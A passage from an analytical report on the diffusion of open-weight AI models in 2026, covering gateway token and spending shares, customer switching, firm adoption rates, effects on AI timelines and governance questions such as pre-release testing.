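| OpenRouter, ten largest developers | March 2026 | 40% | – | *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* |
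| OpenRouter, ten largest developers | Mid-June 2026 | 60% | – | *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* |
| Vercel | December 2025 | 7% | – | Gillin |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11%, later 13% | Under 4% | Vercel; TechCentral.ie |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% | TechCentral.ie |
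| Vercel | September 2026 | Over 71% | About 23% | Banyan Hill |
| Databricks | July 2026 | 7.3% | – | Blake |
| Databricks | November 2026 | 30.9% | – | Blake |

The platforms define open share differently. In its reports on June and July, Vercel counted only four developers that serve their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. That leaves out Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so it understates open use. Databricks counts more model families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, but it compares only the open and closed models it hosts. Its total omits tokens that companies route through Unity Gateway to their own OpenAI accounts, so it probably overstates the open share.

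Press reports on OpenRouter often compare countries rather than open and closed models. Global Times reported that Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion tokens in the week of 5–11 October 2026 and American models 18.97 trillion, out of a total of 172 trillion. These two figures leave almost 40% of the tokens unaccounted for. They probably cover only the ten most-used models, since the top five Chinese models alone processed 81.8 trillion tokens. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but calculating the open-weight share of all usage would require knowing which models processed the remaining tokens.

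### How fast the shares grew

The replicator equation turns two shares into a growth advantage, s, which is the monthly rise in the logarithm of the odds. On Vercel's gateway, the odds of a token going to an open model rose from 7 to 93 in December 2025 to 56 to 44 in August 2026, so

s = [logit(0.56) − logit(0.07)] / 8 = (0.24 + 2.59) / 8 = 0.35 a month

At that rate the odds double about every two months. In the Databricks data, the share rose from 7.3% to 30.9% in four months, so the same calculation gives an s of 0.43 and a doubling time of 1.6 months. If the first value comes from the week of 20 July, when another of Databricks' series begins, the rise took about three and a half months and the odds doubled every 1.4 months.

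These rates are high, but they are weak evidence because an S-curve can be fitted exactly through any two points. For example, fitting the equation to OpenRouter's data for January and August 2025 gives an s of 0.13 and predicts that open models would reach 58% by December. They were back at 25% by then, according to the chart by Demirer and colleagues. Fitting January and December instead gives an s of zero, which hides both the rise and the fall.

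Vercel's intermediate readings allow a better check. If selection had been steady, s would be about the same in every period, but it varied almost fivefold:

| Period in Vercel's data | Open share of tokens | s per month |
|---|---|---|
| December to April | 7% to 13% | 0.17 |
| April to June | 13% to 29% | 0.50 |
| June to July | 29% to 36% | 0.32 |
| July to August | 36% to 56% | 0.82 |
| August to September | 56% to 71% | 0.65 |

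New releases probably explain part of the unevenness. DeepSeek V4 came out in late April, GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July. In July, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway ran on models that had not been there six months earlier, so the set of models behind the open share keeps changing, and each launch can alter that share. The investor Tunguz found a similar pattern on OpenRouter, where each cluster of open releases lifted use to a new plateau. Growth of this kind can look steady if one compares only the start and end points.

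A single large customer can also shift the open share as much as months of selection would. Suppose a gateway processes 90 trillion tokens a month through closed models and 10 trillion through open ones. If a new application then sends 100 trillion tokens a month to an open model, the open share rises from 10% to 55% and the open-to-closed odds increase elevenfold, although no existing customer has changed anything.

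Software that chooses models for customers can also change the share. On 13 August Databricks announced Smart Routing, which selects a model for each coding task. If it often selects open models, part of the rise since July reflects Databricks' routing rules rather than each customer's own decision.

### New work or existing work?

If new models displace existing ones, the existing ones should lose use soon after a strong competitor launches. Demirer and colleagues studied several launches on OpenRouter and Azure. Anthropic's new Sonnet models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly took use from older ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 also became popular, but no other model lost much use straight away.

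Demirer and colleagues conclude that customers see a new Sonnet as a better version of the old one, but don't see other companies' models as close substitutes. The Gemini and Grok launches seem to have mostly increased total use. But a launch study can miss displacement of work that hasn't started yet. If a company builds a new product on Gemini that it would otherwise have built on GPT, OpenAI loses that business even though its existing usage doesn't fall. These models are all closed, so their launches are only indirect evidence about open ones.

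Vercel's data on two open-weight launches show both patterns. GLM-5.2 took 76% of its family's June tokens in barely two weeks, much as a new Sonnet replaces an old one. Kimi K3 had 82% of Kimi's tokens by the last week of July, but the family's total volume had more than quadrupled, and older Kimi models had lost only a little. K3 therefore mostly added to its family's usage, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did.

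Whether closed models lost work overall depends on absolute volumes. Vercel reports shares and total growth, and one can combine them. Total volume grew by 59% in July, so if June's total is 100, July's is 159:

| Developer | June volume | July volume | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32 | 47 | +48% |
| Google | 24 | 17 | −29% |
| OpenAI | 10 | 20 | +98% |
| DeepSeek | 23 | 40 | +76% |
| Four open-weight developers together | 29 | 57 | +97% |
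| All others, mostly closed | 71 | 102 | +43% |

Closed models lost share in July, but they processed over 40% more tokens than in June, and spending on them rose by about 30%. Most of the month's change was therefore growth, which was faster for open models.

Google is the exception, and its decline is the clearest case in these data of a closed developer losing usage to an open one. Its volume fell by almost a third while the gateway as a whole grew quickly. According to Vercel, most of the token share that Google lost went to DeepSeek, mainly in consumer-facing work. In personal assistants, Google's share fell by more than half in one month, while DeepSeek's more than tripled.

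Even here, displacement accounts for only part of DeepSeek's growth. DeepSeek gained 17 units and Google lost 7, so if every lost token had gone to DeepSeek, that would cover about two fifths of the gain. These are net figures, so Google may have lost more than 7 units of old work while winning some new work. But Vercel describes Google's April volume as a surge that later unwound, so some of the lost work may have ended rather than moved to another model.

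It is harder to tell whether use of closed models fell in August. Open models' share of tokens was 56%, so closed models processed fewer tokens than in July unless total volume grew by at least 45%. Total volume had grown by 29% in June and 59% in July. Closed developers' share of spending fell only from 91% to 86%, so they earned more than in July if total spending grew by more than about 6%, even if their models processed fewer tokens.

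Other evidence also points to slower growth in the use of closed models rather than a general decline. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* found that closed models' daily tokens on OpenRouter rose between March and June 2026, though open models' tokens rose much faster. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) draws on payments by American businesses that use its corporate spending platform. In October, their token spending rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. Both companies had cut prices since the summer, so these businesses probably got more closed-model tokens for nearly the same spending.

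Use of closed models might have grown much faster without open ones. That would be a real loss to closed developers, but not displacement in the strict sense, and usage records cannot measure it directly.

### Switching inside and between companies

Vercel's customers move a lot of work between models. Vercel looked at thousands of teams that had processed more than 10 million tokens in both June and July. Between the two months, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6%, but it would have stayed level if customers had kept June's mix.

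Much of this switching was from expensive closed models to cheaper closed ones. OpenAI's average price per token fell by 42% in July because 85% of its added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, its cheapest GPT-5 model. In August, nine in ten teams that were using Claude Fable 5 cut back on it, and more of them moved to Claude Opus 5 than to any other model, according to TechCentral.ie. Opus 5 is also an Anthropic model and costs about half as much per token. But a quarter of the teams that Vercel studied in July paid at least 20% more per token than in June, typically because they had started with very cheap models and moved to more expensive ones.

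Teams seem to have become less loyal to model developers by the autumn. In Vercel's November index, reported in Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines*, six in ten teams that switched models also switched developers, and four in five moved to a newer model. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) puts the half-life of a typical model on Vercel's gateway at about six weeks. Kim found that only 8% of public projects replaced their provider when a closed model was retired, so Vercel's customers are either much less attached to their providers than those projects were or find it much easier to leave.

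An interruption in June suggests that customers who have to leave a model may not return. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June but suspended access until 1 July after a US export-control directive took effect on 12 June. When access resumed, the model's daily volume on Vercel returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Many of the first teams had probably only been testing it, though, since they had access for just a few days.

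### What companies adopt and pay for

Payment records show little sign that companies are leaving the leading closed developers. In September 2026, 43.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*. A month later, Anthropic's share had risen to 44.8% and OpenAI's was unchanged. Fewer than 1% paid Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models. But this figure is a poor measure of open-weight use because a company can run Mistral's models without paying Mistral, or pay for them as part of a cloud bill.

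Businesses on Ramp are moving some usage away from the most expensive models. Fortune (2026) reports that these models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. The average price per million tokens was 68 cents, down from a peak of $1.15 in March. Ramp found that the average price fell another 21% in October while spending rose about 2%, which implies that token use grew by almost 30%. The top closed models (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) still accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than in September.

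Use of frontier models can fall without companies moving to open ones. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku are cheap but closed, so a company that switches from Sol to Luna lowers the frontier share without adopting an open model. Ramp's published figures don't separate switches to cheaper closed models from switches to open ones.

Surveys suggest that many large companies use both kinds of model. Mozilla found that 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57% open models, according to Business Standard. The two figures add to 130%, so at least 30% use both. Between 16% and 43% use only closed models, depending on how much the groups overlap.

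Vercel's figure for June was much lower. About one in eight of its enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production. Vercel counts only models that handle customers' live traffic through its gateway, while a company may report adopting open models after a few trials or because it runs a small one on its own servers. Neither figure measures the share of work that open models do.

Companies use more models as their volume of work grows. Constellation Research reports that, on average, Vercel's teams with 100 to 1,000 requests a month regularly used one model, those with 100,000 to a million used eight, and those with more than 10 million used 35. Constellation expects large companies to adopt open-weight models as additions to the models they already use, for routine classification or the repetitive steps in an agent's work.

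Databricks also publishes the share of companies that use two or more providers, but its method biases the trend upwards. It counts every provider a company has used since 20 July, so a company that tried Qwen for one day in August still counts as a Qwen user in November.

### Why open models get the tokens and closed ones the money

In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway and received 14% of the spending. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, calculated that the average closed token therefore cost about 7.8 times as much as the average open one. If p is the open share of tokens and r is that price ratio, then

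open share of spending = p / (p + r(1−p))

With r at 7.8, open models would need about 89% of all tokens to receive half of the money.

The ratio corresponds to an 87% discount, which is close to the roughly 90% that Demirer and colleagues found for open models in 2025 only by coincidence. Demirer and colleagues compared models with equal benchmark scores, while Vaughan-Nichols compared the two groups across all the work they were doing, including hard programming by Claude and simple chat by DeepSeek. Closed developers have cut their prices since 2025, so the discount for equal capability has probably shrunk, and differences in the type of work must explain more of the gap.

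The same gap exists within closed developers. From 4 to 16 September, two of OpenAI's more expensive models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 27% of OpenAI's tokens on the gateway and 71% of the spending on its models, according to TechCentral.ie. On average, a token from these two cost about 6.6 times as much as one from OpenAI's other models. The division is therefore mainly between cheap and expensive models, with open models mostly in the cheap group.

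In July, open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway more than doubled, while their share of tokens rose only from 29% to 36%. More than 90% of the gain in spending share went to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose new models cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's volume grew a lot, but its share of spending barely increased.

Companies pay more for models on tasks where mistakes are expensive. DeepSeek processed nearly a third of coding tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, but Anthropic received more than 80% of the coding spending. In June, work for other businesses made up 46% of tokens and 60% of spending, while consumer applications made up 43% of tokens and 26% of spending. On OpenRouter, Tunguz found that 84% of tokens went to models below the state of the art. The six models that processed most of those tokens delivered about 77% of frontier performance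 for 2.5% of Fable 5's price.

Finer breakdowns by task are less reliable. In April, Vercel reported that back-office agents, which handle a company's internal administrative work, accounted for 15% of tokens and 6% of spending. In June, the figures were 5% and 14%. Because the two shares nearly swapped in two months, it is more likely that Vercel changed how it classifies tasks than that the work itself changed.

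A few heavy users can shift both measures. According to Ramp, 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies on its platform. They spend a median of $10,200 per employee each month on AI, while the typical business spends $16.32. If the top 1% moved a quarter of their spending to open models, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a fifth of this revenue, even if every other customer stayed. Most of the top 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, which are likely to have the engineers to switch.

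Agents further increase heavy users' token use, because a single agent job can use as many tokens as thousands of short questions. This helps explain why Business Standard found open models ahead of closed ones on OpenRouter in tokens but not in requests.

The spending gap appears to have narrowed since the summer. Anthropic received at least 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway every month from December 2025 to August 2026. According to Clubic, its share was about 32% in the November index, while OpenAI's had risen from about 9% in December 2025 to almost 15%. Open-weight models probably took part of what Anthropic lost, since their share of spending had reached 23% in September. But image and video models also had their best month, and models that make decisions instead of generating text now handle nearly a third of requests, so some of the money may have gone to other kinds of product.

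### How well the platforms represent the market

Gateways attract customers who want to try many models and switch easily, so their usage data probably overstates how fast the whole market is moving. A company that is happy using only Claude has little reason to go through OpenRouter. Clubic makes the same objection to Vercel's findings about loyalty, since easy switching is one of the main attractions of Vercel's gateway.

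Another problem with OpenRouter's rankings, besides free trials, is that developers sometimes test new models there anonymously. Business Standard lists Owl Alpha, an anonymous model that was among the five most used in June 2026, as open-weight. Users probably could not download the weights of a model whose maker had not yet identified itself.

The gateways also miss a large amount of open-weight use. Constellation Research reports that Fireworks, a host of open models, claims to process more than 40 trillion tokens a day, compared with about 25 trillion a day (172 trillion a week) for all of OpenRouter. Fireworks also says that more than 95% of its traffic goes to models that customers have specialised with their own data. Such use is unlikely to appear on a public leaderboard.

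Databricks' customers are probably more like ordinary large companies than OpenRouter's are. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Databricks was 31% in November, less than half of Vercel's 71% in September, and the Databricks figure leaves out tokens that customers buy directly from closed developers. For large companies as a whole, the open-weight share is therefore more likely to be under a third than over a half. Software start-ups that pay for every token themselves have a stronger reason to switch, and Vercel's figure may be a fair guide to what many of them do.

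## What diffusion speed implies for AI timelines

Customers can move trillions of tokens to a new open-weight model within weeks, but that doesn't mean AI as a whole is advancing faster. Arguments about AI timelines often mix up three dates for the same capability:

- The frontier date is when a developer first has a model with the capability.
- The download date is when anyone can get the weights of such a model.
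- The wide-use date is when a stated share of potential users rely on it.

The frontier date is the hardest to observe, because developers may keep a finished model private for months. Open-weight developers may also sell access to a model before they publish its weights. For example, Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Raymond, 2026, *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*).

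An open-weight release can also make some of a developer's capabilities downloadable before others. Before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, it removed cyber-related material from the training data. According to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a version without this restriction scored 90.5%. The release therefore let anyone download K3.1 Pro's coding skills, but not all the cyber skills Moonshot could produce.

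### Adding up the delay

Suppose a closed model with a new capability comes out on 1 January, and an open-weight model matches it four months later, on 1 May. Suppose also that 2% of potential users rely on open-weight models for this capability almost at once, and that the replicator equation describes what happens next. The time until a third of potential users rely on them is

[logit(1/3) − logit(0.02)] / s = (−0.69 + 3.89) / s = 3.2/s months

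With s at 0.35 a month, the rate at which open models gained token share on Vercel's gateway up to August 2026, this takes about nine months. The wide-use date is then early February of the next year, 13 months after the closed model's release. Slower growth makes the delay much longer:

| Growth advantage s, per month | Where the rate comes from | Adoption lag | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Open models' token share on Vercel | 9 months | 13 months |
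| 0.11 | Chinese models' share of new derivatives | 29 months | 33 months |
| 0.03 | Share of US firms that use any AI | 8.5 years | Almost 9 years |

If open-weight developers caught up in two months instead of four, the total delay would fall by 15% at the Vercel gateway's rate but by only 2% at the rate for US firms. The Vercel rate describes open models as a group, which suits this example because later open-weight models will also have the capability, and few single models stay current long enough to reach a third of users.

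### How many doublings is a four-month lag?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, such as 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time of METR's 80% measure at 4.2 months.

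At that pace, a four-month lag is about one doubling. When the best closed model can do 16-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can do 8-hour tasks. A year later they can do 128-hour and 64-hour tasks, so the difference has grown from 8 hours to 64 even though the lag is still four months. With a lag of six to eight months, which fits the wider evidence better, open-weight models could do tasks between a quarter and about a third as long as the best closed models. By the wide-use date in the gateway example, 13 months after the closed model's release, new closed models could do tasks almost ten times as long.

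These calculations combine measurements made on different scales. Most lag estimates come from sets of fairly short tests, while the doubling time refers to task length. Open-weight models seem to fall further behind as tasks get longer. For example, GLM-5.2's lag on cyber tasks grew from four months to almost seven. A four-month lag on short tests may therefore be closer to two doublings in task length.

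### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

Capabilities can spread even if nobody publishes any weights, because training a model of a given quality gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h gives the number of computing operations that an investment buys, and f_a gives the performance that a developer can get from those operations. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. Both improvements lower the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). They also increase the performance that a given investment buys, which helps the largest developers too (the performance effect).

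Pilz and colleagues cite a fall in the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. They also cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, those rates would halve the cost of a given level of performance about every six and a half months.

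Suppose a new capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost keeps falling at that rate. A company with $100 million can afford it in about 22 months, and a group with $10 million in a little over three and a half years. But by the time the $100 million company can train it, another $1 billion buys the leader ten times as much effective computation as before. The leader therefore has a better capability by the time more developers have the original one.

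Pilz and colleagues discuss several things that would change this result:

- Performance ceilings let others catch up. Classifiers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth little.
- Leaders can increase their spending. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4.
- Leaders may keep better methods secret, in which case their own costs fall faster than everyone else's.
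- A developer that publishes weights lets others skip the cost of training altogether.

The last point matters most for open-weight models. In the example, the $10 million group would have to wait more than three and a half years to train the model itself, but if another developer publishes a matching model after four months, the group can download it then. The performance effect still helps the leaders, so they can keep a lasting lead at the frontier even if others can download models early.

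### What a small group can do with the weights

A group that has downloaded a model still needs enough computing power to run it. Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* points out that most consumers can't use K3's frontier abilities for this reason. The table compares the hardware for K3 and for Kimi K2.6, a smaller model from April 2026. K2.6 has 1.04 trillion parameters, according to the cloud company Lambda, and K3 has 2.8 trillion.

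| Model | Hardware | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4 NVIDIA B300 chips | $9–12 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 NVIDIA B300 chips | $18–24 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 older NVIDIA H100 chips | $64 |

The B300 requirements come from vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* and *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* lists rental prices of $2.26 to $3.00 per chip. K3 barely fits on eight of these chips, and K3.1 Pro needs as much memory, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). Buying the hardware costs far more upfront. Raymond expects a usable K3 server to need 12 to 16 NVIDIA H200 chips and to cost ¥100 million to ¥200 million, on the order of a million US dollars.

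The H100 example comes from the cloud company Hyperstack's own trial, reported in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). The download took about 32 minutes, and the model was ready for use eleven minutes after launch. According to its log, the server had room for only 140,352 tokens across all requests, although Hyperstack emphasises that it accepts K3's full context of a million tokens. With the maximum of 49 simultaneous requests, each would have fewer than 2,900 tokens on average, which is far too few for most coding jobs.

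How many copies of a model a group can run depends on the work. A copy here is one conversation or agent being served at a given moment. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B300* measured 3,504 tokens a second per chip, input plus output, when each user received 50 tokens a second. The test requests had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so each took about 20 seconds and used 450 tokens a second. One chip could therefore serve about eight copies, and the four-chip server about 31, at a cost of $0.29 to $0.39 per copy per hour.

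Coding agents need more computation because they resend so much text. SemiAnalysis measured 6,083 tokens a second per chip for K3 on coding-agent work, at $0.10 to $0.14 per million tokens. If output makes up 1% of the tokens, as in the earlier coding example, eight chips could serve about ten agents that write continuously at 50 tokens a second. If the agents spent much of their time waiting for programs to run, more of them could share the chips.

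With $1 million a year, a small group could therefore keep 300 to 400 copies of K2.6 answering short requests round the clock, or keep about 50 K3 coding agents running. That would help a university laboratory a lot, but it is little compared with what researchers at a leading developer use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, or almost $900,000 a year. The group would get more text for its money by renting chips, though from a weaker model. But its whole budget would be only slightly more than the cost of that one researcher's agents, and running the models would leave nothing for training experiments.

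### Whether diffusion changes the frontier date

Fast diffusion could bring the frontier date forward by giving more researchers strong models. Outsiders do improve open-weight models. For example, Moonshot published its code for one of K3's new components, and an independent programmer made it faster on H100 chips. The developers of vLLM tested the changes within a day and added them to their software. But the changes only made K3 cheaper to run, not more capable.

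Strong models also help build their successors. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising low-level chip code late in the model's development. This happened before Moonshot published the weights, so it is evidence that AI speeds up research, but not that open release does.

Developers with the newest models get the most help from AI in their research. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If progress was steady, the rate in June was about a third, so outsiders using a model four months behind would get noticeably less help, even with as much computing power as OpenAI. Pilz and colleagues also suggest that large developers could use their computing power to run more automated researchers and extend their lead. Open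 weights probably speed up frontier research a little, mostly by giving closed developers cheaper methods to copy.

Diffusion could also delay the frontier date by reducing closed developers' revenue, leaving them less to invest. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that cheap, capable open models will turn AI models into a commodity, with disastrous effects on frontier developers' profit margins. Open developers would not collect most of the lost revenue, because at an 87% discount, a customer who moves $1 of work to an open model pays hosts only 13 cents. The annualized revenue of Moonshot, an open developer, passed $1 billion in August 2026, according to Mint, while Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's at over $65 billion that month.

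So far, closed developers' revenue has grown quickly despite this competition. Anthropic's chip commitments, at nearly 13 times its annualized sales, imply annualized sales of about $32 billion in early 2026, so its revenue roughly doubled by August. OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, and *The Business Times* put it at over $40 billion in August 2026. Axios reported almost $70 billion in late September, but it relied on unnamed sources. The rapid growth of open models over the same period didn't shrink the closed developers, though it may have slowed their growth. Much of OpenAI's income comes from ChatGPT subscribers, who can't easily replace the model they use.

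This growth may have since slowed, as Ramp's business customers barely increased their spending on either company's tokens in October. Leading developers rely on investors as well as revenue, so a loss of investor confidence could reduce spending before sales fall. *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors*, a Bloomberg article in Business Standard, notes that the release of DeepSeek's R1 wiped almost $600 billion off NVIDIA's market value in one day. It predicts that K3 will put pressure on American developers' prices but sustain investment in infrastructure, because such a large model needs so much memory.

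If lost revenue permanently cut a developer's training budget by 20%, a rough calculation suggests the developer would reach each level of computation about two months later. This assumes that the computation used to train the largest models keeps doubling about every six months, as it has since 2010 according to an estimate cited by Pilz and colleagues. A lasting slowdown in growth would be more serious. If computation doubled every nine months instead, a sixteenfold increase would take three years rather than two.

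Competition from open models might also push closed developers to release models sooner, since each model has less time to earn a premium. The evidence is indirect. Leading closed models now come out more than twice as often as in the reasoning era, but competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could explain this just as well. Some developers have also called for a slower pace.

An earlier release wouldn't necessarily change the frontier date. If a developer keeps a finished model private for two months instead of seven, customers get it five months sooner, but the developer reached the capability on the same date. Competitors can also start learning from the model's outputs sooner, which may bring the download date forward. The frontier date would move only if competitive pressure led developers to invest more or to skip work that slows development.

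These effects partly offset each other, so diffusion has probably moved the frontier date by months at most, and it isn't clear whether earlier or later. A collapse in investment would change that, but there is no sign of one in the 2026 revenue figures.

### Firms adopt AI more slowly than they change models

Companies that already use AI can move to a new model quickly, but most American firms were not using AI in mid-2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, about 40% in the information sector, and about 14% in retail.

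The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) gives the rise on the same Census question as 18% to 22% over the eight months to July 2026. In the replicator equation, this gives

s = [logit(0.22) − logit(0.18)] / 8 = (−1.27 + 1.52) / 8 = 0.03 a month

Open models gained token share on Vercel about eleven times as fast as firms adopted AI. If firms' adoption continued at the same rate, half of them would use AI by late 2029. This projection is rough, because errors of half a percentage point in the two survey figures could change the estimated rate, s, by a quarter.

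Earlier Census figures are not comparable because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. It now asks about use in any business function. Data from the older question helped create the impression that adoption had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used those data to estimate that 11% of Americans, weighted by employment, used AI at work, and that this share had recently fallen.

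Other surveys give much higher figures than the Census figure of 18% for late 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites one in which 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and another in which executives' answers implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen thinks the main reason for the gap is that the Census counts firms equally, and most firms are small, while the other surveys give more weight to large employers.

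But weighting firms by number of employees can explain only part of the gap with the executives' survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that it raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which leaves 46 percentage points unexplained. Allen's other explanations, such as the wording of the questions and executives' wish to appear up to date, may therefore matter more than the analysis suggests.

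Many firms use AI only lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, 69% of which used AI. The executives themselves used it for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 89% of firms reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. Goldman Sachs surveyed former participants in its US small-business programme in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

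A better open-weight model can spread quickly among software companies and still have little effect on the wider economy for years. Most firms that don't use AI could already buy access to a capable model cheaply, so a further price cut is unlikely to make them start.

### What forecasts assume about open models

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, usually predict the frontier date. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 as its estimate for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI and reports a median expert forecast of 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Whether anyone publishes the weights affects these dates only through the effects of diffusion on research,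 investment and release decisions.

Forecasts that extend METR's trend include open models indirectly, because closed developers already faced competition from open-weight models in the years the trend covers. Extending the trend assumes that this competition will affect progress about as much as before. If open models began to take a large share of closed developers' revenue, these forecasts could become unreliable.

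Estimating a download date means adding a capability lag to the frontier date, so it matters whether that lag is shrinking. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, which had been narrowing since mid-2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, didn't take this date very seriously. When he repeated the exercise for 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap stayed at just under five months.

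On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier. That gap was shorter than Dborin's average. For now, it is safer to assume that open models will reach a capability several months after closed ones than that they will soon catch up.

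## What fast diffusion implies for governance

If open-weight models reach each new capability several months after closed ones, governments and companies have those months to prepare. After that they have much less control over who uses the capability, because nobody can take published weights back. Rules for open-weight models therefore have to apply mainly before release. By December 2026 the United States, China and the European Union had taken quite different approaches.

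### What publication changes

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI notes that publishing the weights permanently ends these options, since people can copy the files, run them on private systems and remove the safeguards. Some models are released with few safeguards. In joint tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 helped with software exploits and attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder.

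Because published weights can't be recalled, testing before release is worth more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of enabling attacks that cause $10 billion of damage, and three months of testing would reveal whether it does. Releasing it without testing would bring an extra $200 million in benefits. If the model is open-weight, the expected damage is $500 million, so the developer should wait. A closed developer could withdraw the model after the first attacks. If that cut the damage by 90%, the expected damage would be $50 million and immediate release would be better. The case for waiting is weaker if another developer is about to publish an equivalent model, because the damage may then happen anyway.

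### Attackers need availability, defenders need adoption

Many companies stay with Claude or GPT because switching to an open-weight model would require testing and legal review. Someone planning a cyberattack can skip most of that work, so it does little to prevent misuse.

For example, suppose 100,000 organisations could use a new open-weight model, and 20 of them are criminal groups with the necessary skill and hardware. A month after release, 2% of the organisations rely on the model. If criminal groups adopted it at the same rate, fewer than one of the 20 would have it on average. But they have good reason to download it at once, so all 20 might have it by then.

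Adoption matters much more for defence than for attack. A better security tool makes a hospital safer only after the hospital has bought it, installed it and trained someone to use it. Slow adoption of AI by ordinary firms can therefore help attackers, who don't have to wait for anyone's approval.

Wide adoption also matters for crimes that many people with little skill commit, such as simple fraud. Most of these people can't afford the hardware for the largest models, so they depend on an app or a host, which can refuse to serve them. This protection is weaker where a small model is good enough, because it can run on a home computer.

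### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", which she thinks society should use to build defences. She was responding to proposals to keep dangerous models from spreading at all by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models.

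Her objection distinguishes between rules aimed at the frontier and rules aimed at a fixed capability. A frontier rule applies to whichever models are most advanced, and only a few companies can afford to train those. A rule aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people as the capability gets cheaper. A ban on publishing weights would only delay the spread of such a capability, because falling training costs would let smaller groups build a model that has it within a few years.

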